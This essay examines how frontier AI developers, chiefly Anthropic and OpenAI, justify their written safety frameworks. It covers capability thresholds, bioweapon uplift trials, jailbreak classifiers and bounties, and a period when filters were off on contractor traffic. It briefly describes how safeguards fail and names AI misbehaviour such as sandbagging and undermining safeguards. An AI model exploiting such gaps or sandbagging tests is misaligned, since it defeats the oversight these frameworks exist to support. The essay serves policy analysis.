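# How frontier AI developers justify governing themselves through written safety frameworks

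## What safety frameworks are and why developers have to defend them

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model poses one. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed within eighteen months, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit research group that introduced the idea. The companies govern themselves through these documents, since their own staff write and apply the rules. They have therefore had to explain to legislators, customers and critics why anyone should rely on this arrangement.

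### What a framework contains

A developer first chooses risk domains, the kinds of catastrophe it thinks a model could help cause. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some companies also test for mass persuasion or for models that deceive their developers. For each domain, the developer describes capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. It then tests how close its models are to those thresholds. Testers are supposed to elicit a model's full capabilities, because a model that refuses to answer or lacks the right tools looks less capable than it is.

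There are two kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone who has them can run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get from a released model, through trained refusals, filters, monitoring and customer vetting. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" capability requires security controls during development and deployment safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

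Company staff make the decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how each harm might come about. Outsiders mostly test or advise at the developer's invitation. Anthropic went a little further in April 2026, giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. All twelve companies in METR's comparison address accountability in their frameworks, but only nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

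The differences are clearest in the wording on biology. METR compared the texts in December 2025, but Anthropic and Meta have since replaced theirs.

| Developer | Risk domains | Biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; AI research; cyber operations under continuing assessment | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and deploying, such a weapon |
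| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Help to actors of low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as a small unskilled cell carrying out complex laboratory work |

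The comparisons in the last column matter a great deal. For example, Meta's word "uniquely", read literally, lets the company discount a danger that someone else's model already poses.

### One commitment from threshold to release

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y". Anthropic acted on one when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

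The rule in force was version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The table gives its threshold for weapons, CBRN-3. Anthropic must protect any model that reaches this threshold against both misuse and theft, using AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of its numbered sets of safeguards. If Anthropic cannot show that a model falls sufficiently far below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

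The most direct test was an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, gives average scores of 25% for the internet-only group and 63% for the group using Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift from its sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, was 1.70 times. Anthropic concluded from its own analysis that the risk would stay acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 times or less and would rise significantly at 5 times or more.

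Opus 4 passed on the number alone, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That seems right, because if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been over 2.8, and each average had a margin of 13 points. The other results were mixed. On one long virology task the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 level at which Anthropic counts a result as a sign that a model has reached the ASL-3 threshold. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well short of the bar of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Every participant in the uplift trial hit critical failures.

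Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards. Separate language models, which the company calls Constitutional Classifiers, read what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of material, at first only on biological weapons. Slower systems look for attacks that got past them. A bounty rewards researchers who report a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably defeats the protections. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic requires two people to authorise access and limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that copying out a file as large as a model would take a long time. In a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company says it is not trying to stop users from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula for sarin.

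Anthropic then released Opus 4. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4, as its policy required, but had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3. It kept the right to withdraw the extra protections if later tests cleared the model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was unsure the danger was real but could not rule it out.

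This is decent evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does at a release, because Anthropic accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions before it knew that it had to. It does not show that the tests measure the danger. Anthropic concedes that a trial on paper is a much weaker proxy for a real attempt, which takes materials and perhaps hands-on laboratory skill, and that it relies on a probabilistic model to get from trial scores to real-world risk. It also keeps some thresholds and results secret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg start from the Opus 4 decision and examine exactly how the company reached it.

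Other developers offered less to examine. Among the seven companies in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic gets credit for such a trial. (OpenAI and Meta had assessed the biological risks of earlier models, as METR notes, so the count probably reflects the models then current.)

### From one policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta that December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) quotes the framework's rule that OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024. The launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), described the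 framework as exploratory and planned full implementation by early 2025.

Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all four developers above, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text, which survives in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has eight numbered promises. The companies undertook to:

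- assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
- say how they will keep risks within those thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold;
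- keep investing in this work, and assign roles and resources for it inside the company;
- report publicly on how they carry it out, except where disclosure would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
- explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks and the company's adherence, "if at all".

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* summarized the commitments as a promise not to develop or deploy systems whose risks the companies cannot sufficiently mitigate. That is accurate but incomplete. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Nobody outside the company is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold.

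Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* explicitly tied the framework to the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six signatories without a framework at the time of writing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The commitments carry no penalty for failing to publish one.

Some laws now require safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Developers therefore have more choice about what they put in their frameworks than about whether to have one.

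### The objection, and what a defence can claim

An AI developer writes the rules in its own safety framework, judges whether they apply, and profits from the releases they might prevent. Any defence of a framework has to address this conflict of interest. Anthropic's history has several examples, partly because the company publishes so much of it.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not defined ASL-4 when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, and version 2.2 of its framework leaves the content of the ASL-4 standards to "a future update". According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic acknowledged in a review of its own compliance, published with that revision, that it had finished one round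 of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 security standard to a model, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

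Each of these changes may have been sensible. Three days is a short delay, and rushed tests are worse. But outsiders have little except the company's word to judge by, and the company had products waiting for release. The objection holds even if the company acted in good faith. With Opus 4, Anthropic used its discretion against its commercial interest, but a company in more of a hurry might have treated an uplift of 2.53 as a pass because it was below the limit of 2.8.

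Developers defend their frameworks with different claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the framework reduces risk. To support this claim, a developer has to point to something it would have done differently without the framework. The classifiers on Opus 4 are a plausible example.

A developer may claim that a framework is better than early regulation. Evidence about the framework alone cannot settle this, because the comparison is with a law that legislators did not pass. Readers have to guess what the law would have said and how quickly it would have gone out of date.

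A developer may also claim that its framework helps bring about good regulation by testing rules that a legislature can later adopt. Anthropic expresses a similar hope in the introduction to its policy, that it will be a prototype for other companies and might also inform regulators.

A safety framework that protects nobody might still make a useful first draft of a statute, while one that works well might delay the statute by persuading legislators that they need not act. A company that calls regulation premature should also explain when it will stop being premature. Otherwise it could keep saying so indefinitely while offering to prepare the way for law.

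### Where the companies make their case

The reasons themselves are scattered over several kinds of document, and they are not equally good evidence of what a company thinks.

Launch posts are the easiest to find and the most polished, and they show which reasons a company wants the public to hear. Meta's post argues for open-source AI and American technological leadership before it describes the framework, and this order suggests that Meta had particular readers in mind. Launch posts can also contain admissions that go against the company's interest, and those deserve attention. Dragan and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that stronger safeguards may slow innovation and make a model's capabilities less widely available.

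The introductions to the frameworks matter more, because employees have to work under the text that follows. The frameworks also come in dated versions, of which Anthropic lists nine between September 2023 and July 2026, so readers can check which reasons the company kept and which it dropped once they became inconvenient.

Executives explain their reasoning most fully in essays and interviews, often including doubts that a corporate text would leave out. These statements bind no one, though, and an executive may be speaking for a faction or only for themselves. When executives testify, they answer questions they did not choose, and legislators can compare their answers with what the company does later. But they also prepare their testimony knowing that the legislators might regulate them.

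Letters on bills are the least readable of these sources and probably the most useful on the question of law. A company can support regulation in general without committing to anything specific, but in a letter it has to say which clauses it would accept and which it wants removed, and those clauses may soon bind it. The letters are still lobbying, so they are more reliable evidence of a company's position than of its reasons.

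## Anthropic's case that a written policy forces safeguards and serves as a prototype for regulation

Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it was also the first company that had to defend one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so six weeks later, on 1 November 2023, in a speech at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, which Anthropic released as *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

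Amodei's argument starts from the premise that AI models in general improve at a predictable rate, because the improvement comes from computing power, which he said was growing eightfold a year. But it is very hard to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, and some skills, such as constructing a biological weapon, are dangerous. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a rocket booster.

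A developer in this position cannot list every hazard beforehand and design against it, but it can test often and decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals as it put more computing power into training, so that it would not create one unknowingly. Under its if-then commitments, a bad result would stop it from releasing the model or training a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place. Committing in advance matters because once a finished model is waiting for release, everyone who has to interpret the test results has a reason to find them reassuring.

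This is a good argument for regular tests and a fixed protocol, but not for having the developer write the protocol, since a government agency could run the same tests. Amodei answered that policies like Anthropic's were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped that governments would take the best parts of each developer's policy and turn them into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight, rather than copy Anthropic's text, which he called almost certainly imperfect. He expected the company to learn a great deal from carrying out its policy.

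Calling the policy a prototype for regulation is a modest claim, since a prototype can fail and still be useful. But the claim depends on a government eventually writing the regulation. If none does, only the company's own policy will exist.

### The four mechanisms and Anthropic's verdict on them

Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of the policy. In the announcement, it described four ways it had hoped the policy would reduce risk and assessed how each had turned out.

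Anthropic wanted its policy to be a forcing function inside the company, a rule that gets necessary work done by blocking progress until it is finished. If staff cannot launch a model until a safeguard exists, the people who want the launch also start to want the safeguard. In 2023, Amodei had already advised other companies to write their safety promises into product and research plans, and to make staff expect that a missed safety deadline would delay training and releases. He had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs, which he thought showed employees that the leadership was serious.

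Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top, in which one company's stronger safety practices push its rivals to match them. Other developers would see the policy and write similar ones, which might eventually become industry standards or inform laws.

Anthropic also intended the capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. When a model reached one, Anthropic would install the safeguards itself and then show others its evidence. It expected the thresholds to create a consensus about risk that did not exist in 2023.

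Anthropic knew that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by states. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough to need these safeguards, the danger would be obvious and governments would coordinate with it.

These mechanisms depend on one another. Governments are more likely to help once a consensus about the danger exists, and that consensus requires thresholds that produce clear evidence. Anthropic controls only the forcing function.

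Anthropic considered the forcing function a success. It also considered the race to the top a success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had begun to require them. The hoped-for consensus "did not play out in practice", although Anthropic saw some effect. Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic therefore restructured the policy and dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It still wants governments involved. In June, Anthropic (2026) published proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government, arguing that no single actor can make society resilient to advanced AI.

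Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a list of the ways its main safety policy has disappointed it, which few companies do. But it attributes the successes largely to its own work and the failures mostly to immature science and unhelpful politics, so the claimed successes need closer scrutiny than the failures.

### Why jailbreak resistance needed the whole company

Anthropic's main evidence that its policy acts as a forcing function is the ASL-3 safeguards it activated with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It says it developed better classifiers to comply with its own standard, which implies that without the policy the classifiers would have been worse or come later.

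The best support for the claim that a written policy forces safeguards comes from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Karnofsky believes that Claude would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very like the policy. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

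In his account, though, inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, update them as those systems changed, and make them cheap to run without making them too weak. Someone had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. Other companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same classifiers and rules. These tasks fell to different departments, whose staff were busy with other priorities and had their own opinions about what is dangerous.

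An attacker needs only one route that the filters do not cover, so the model is still exposed if most departments do their part but one never does. Karnofsky thinks this would normally have happened, with some people caring about the problem and others not. The policy made robustness a stated goal of the whole company and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to be involved in any company decision that might weaken the filters.

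Karnofsky's account is more convincing than Anthropic's own summary because it explains how a document could change what people do. He also raises doubts himself. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and he worries that the parallel effort to protect model weights drew attention away from duller but broader security improvements. He is not a neutral source, though, because he helped develop and promote the idea of such policies in 2023.

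Anthropic described a rule that blocks a launch until the safeguard is ready. Karnofsky, however, thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had announced the goal publicly and would be embarrassed to miss it. If he is right, a public target might work nearly as well without the rule. But his evidence comes from a period when the policy still contained the rule, so it cannot separate their effects.

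The standard Anthropic met was also lower than the one Amodei had announced. In 2023 he said a released ASL-3 model must never produce dangerous weapons information, even when world experts tried to extract it, and he expected this to require research breakthroughs. By May 2025 the company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

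Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the assessments that version 3.0 requires, repeats this forecast and describes better results. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since the safeguards went live. It was paying up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than a hundred people a month were trying. Bounty hunters and outside testers found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix these than it had hoped. It had also stopped prioritizing the slower monitoring meant to catch attacks after they happened, because it had not found the results useful enough.

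### The route that the filters missed

Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers, and uses the results as human feedback. In August 2026 it disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs, so nobody could notice the problem without going back to the raw transcripts.

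Anthropic then had a model search the affected conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack its models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it admits that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about.

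A company-wide requirement is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but this one covered only the routes that someone had thought of. The policy may still have had an effect, because the filters did run on the products that Anthropic sells. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as "very low". It now says that the rating should have been "low", because the first report had not considered the contractor platforms.

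### The zone of ambiguity

A company can adopt a safeguard on a suspicion, but it needs evidence to persuade competitors and governments to do the same. Anthropic's plan went wrong at this second step because it had assumed that a model would be either below a threshold or above it. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They now pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

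In the February scores, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, beat the human baseline on all four tasks that the company took from LAB-Bench, a set of tests of laboratory knowledge. It also scored 48% on a virology test that includes images, against 22% for human experts. But the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 40% on the same virology test, and Anthropic considered that model safe enough for its weaker ASL-2 safeguards. A test on which weaker models also beat the experts cannot show where the danger begins.

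Anthropic gives three reasons why it is hard to judge real danger from good scores. It does not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people need to turn theory into working experiments. And the tests must use harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

The uplift trial is a more direct test, but as of February Anthropic had not repeated it on Opus 4.6. Anthropic already gives its strongest models the ASL-3 protections, so it keeps this expensive trial for weaker models, where the result could change which safeguards apply. This is a sensible way to allocate a testing budget, but it means that as the models improved, Anthropic collected less of the evidence that might have persuaded anyone else.

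### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Anthropic said it had looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, but it did not name the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match, a trial partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded. However, six days after the date on this paper, Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's trial as still forthcoming, so the match is likely but not certain.

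The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off. Both groups attempted five tasks that together approximate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

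The trial's organisers give these success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the study:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
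| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, the AI models made no detectable difference. But the last row represents only five people in one group and four in the other. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI access reduced success. People with AI access also got further through the work, doing better on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

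The main result can support the view that the danger is exaggerated, although the upper end of the range still leaves room for concern. Opus 4 showed a 2.53-fold uplift in Anthropic's written trial and was also among the models used in the laboratory, where the estimated benefit was much smaller. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since users and tools will both improve.

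The trial was also slow. It ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released several stronger models. Anthropic complains that such studies in general produce results only after better models are available.

Other experts consider the question settled. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The ambiguity also affects Anthropic's next threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about its latest Mythos model depends mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

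### Why caution made the thresholds less persuasive

Part of the difficulty is that the policy required Anthropic to apply safeguards to Opus 4 if it could not rule out the danger. This is a good rule for deciding on safeguards, because nobody has to prove the danger first. But it also means that crossing the threshold is little evidence of danger, and so unlikely to persuade a competitor or legislator who would prefer to do nothing.

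The same uncertainty is more troubling when the required safeguards are not feasible. At ASL-3, Anthropic could be cautious because the protections were feasible. At higher levels, finding that a model had crossed the threshold could have forced the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the pressure removed. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive. A forcing function meant to get people to build a safeguard also gives them a reason to decide they do not need it, and ambiguous tests make that easier.

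### Whether Anthropic's example moved its rivals

Anthropic's evidence for a race to the top is mainly that OpenAI followed it after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. This makes Anthropic's influence on the wording fairly clear, but it is harder to show that the other companies would have done nothing without Anthropic.

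Anthropic's competitors had other reasons to act. Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and Karnofsky was working with METR in 2023 to promote it to developers generally. From May 2024, the Seoul commitments gave the companies that signed them, including Meta, another reason to publish. OpenAI's timing is also ambiguous. Amodei needed about three months of senior staff time to produce Anthropic's policy, so OpenAI, which published three months later, may have quickly imitated it or may already have been working on its own.

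Companies with similar documents also do not necessarily have similar practices, as the Future of Life Institute found when it looked for uplift trials. Anthropic says that some competitors have adopted classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons, but does not name them in the announcement. Their adoption would be better evidence, because running a filter costs more than writing a policy. However, companies seeing similar test results from their models might also have reached the same solution independently.

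If Anthropic's example influences other companies as much as Anthropic claims, it can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. They do find support for a race to the top in one provision, where Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is comparable.

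### Anthropic's best reply

Anthropic could fairly object that nobody can rerun 2025 without the policy, and that no company rule would pass such a test. A more reasonable standard is whether events look the way they should if the policy worked, and the ASL-3 case holds up well by that standard. Anthropic introduced the classifiers before the new laws on frameworks applied to it, and it did not wait for proof of the danger. The laboratory trial that might have provided that proof began after Opus 4 was released and gave no clear answer.

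Anthropic can also point out that much of the evidence against it comes from its own reports. Without them, outsiders would probably not know about the contractor platforms, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. The duty to report may itself be a forcing function. Karnofsky says that when colleagues propose a change to the filters, someone often points out that they will have to explain it in the next public report.

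This is a strong reply to the charge that the policy is only for show, but a weaker answer to the problem of self-assessment, because a company can disclose only the failures it finds. Outsiders have had limited chances to look for the rest. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, on the risk that models automate research and development, with access to some non-public material. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached the same conclusion. That review did not cover biological weapons, where Anthropic had also reported a very low risk while its filters had been off on the contractor platforms for nine months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not.

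## OpenAI's case that safeguards should follow measured capabilities

OpenAI presents its Preparedness Framework more as an operating procedure, in which staff measure what a model can do and choose safeguards to match, whereas Anthropic's defence is largely about how a written policy affects the people who work under it. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its central thesis as a need for "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed".

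This position rests on a wider view that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases AI in stages so that it and the rest of society can learn from each system before a stronger one arrives. In the beta, OpenAI credited this experience with improving its safety work. In an update before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) again named iterative deployment as one of the framework's foundations.

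A company that believes people learn about AI by using it will want a specific reason to delay a release, because nobody outside the company learns from a model that is held back. The framework is meant to identify the few dangers that justify a delay.

### How the purpose changed

The beta began with a complaint that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had fallen far short of what was needed, and much of the document was a research plan. OpenAI would score its models on four kinds of risk, before and after adding safeguards. It would forecast when more dangerous abilities would arrive, so that it had time to prepare, and keep looking for catastrophic risks that nobody had listed yet, which it called "unknown unknowns". OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative.

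Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the more practical aim of unlocking the benefits of powerful models safely. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had been safe to release, in the areas it tracked, because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon. The company would then need reliable safeguards, and building them takes more company-wide planning than running tests.

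The change also fixed a mistake in the beta, under which OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, calls this totally inadequate, because safeguards usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly and fail when someone uses a jailbreak. Version 2 instead requires one report on what the model can do and another on whether the safeguards will work. But the commentary also notes that OpenAI now hardly mentions forecasting. This is a loss, because a company that waits for a measurement before building a safeguard needs to know roughly when the measurement will change.

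### Which dangers qualify

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
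- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it.

Three areas qualified in version 2: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, which the beta had included, did not.

The last criterion reconciles the framework with iterative deployment. Iterative deployment works well for harms that start small and that a company can correct, but not when the first mistake is a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that harms that have never happened may need significant safeguards in advance, even though past releases are an important source of information. The framework is in effect a list of exceptions to iterative deployment, so OpenAI's case depends on whether the list is complete.

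Under the second criterion, OpenAI sets no threshold for a danger it cannot yet measure, however serious. It puts some of these dangers in "Research Categories", which it promises to study but for which it lists only potential responses. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse in a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards. This is a reasonable way to organise research, because staff cannot apply a threshold that nobody can test for. But sandbagging would also make the tests for the three tracked areas unreliable.

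### What High and Critical require

A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new one without precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
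| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

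Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Staff list the plausible ways this release could lead to that harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and how effective it must be.

If the worry is a novice making a known pathogen, for example, OpenAI could argue that the model refuses to help and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. If the worry is that the model itself will cause harm, OpenAI could argue that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no access to systems it could use to do damage.

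The Safety Advisory Group considers this evidence along with the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and a board committee oversees it. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

The procedure specifies who writes which report, but is much less clear about how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" could be used for any dangerous capability and doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. The biology threshold also does not specify whether the model must help nearly every novice or one in ten thousand. OpenAI sets passing scores for its automated tests in advance, but the framework does not include them.

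### Evidence before precaution

Anthropic's rule required it to apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger, whereas OpenAI's rule requires evidence of danger first. If a model's scores on the automated tests stay below the levels set in advance, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the High capability level and recommend no further action.

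There is a good case for tying safeguards to measured capabilities. Safeguards cost money and block some harmless requests, so it makes sense to use them where tests show a need. Outsiders can also challenge a measurement more easily than a suspicion, and a finding based on evidence should persuade rivals more easily than one made out of caution, like Anthropic's. But if the tests are poor, a dangerous model may get no extra protection.

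OpenAI does leave room for precaution. In version 2 it promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* states that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. By December 2025 the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's short Bloomberg item *OpenAI* (2025).

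OpenAI went further in August 2026, after its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, performed so strongly in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements while the tests continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic took a similar precaution with Opus 4, but Anthropic's rule required it, while OpenAI's left more to staff judgement.

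### The gap that OpenAI admitted

A process led by measurement works only if the tests keep up with the models. Around the time of version 2, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests allow more frequent checks, and version 2 adds slower "deep dives" by experts to validate those tests.

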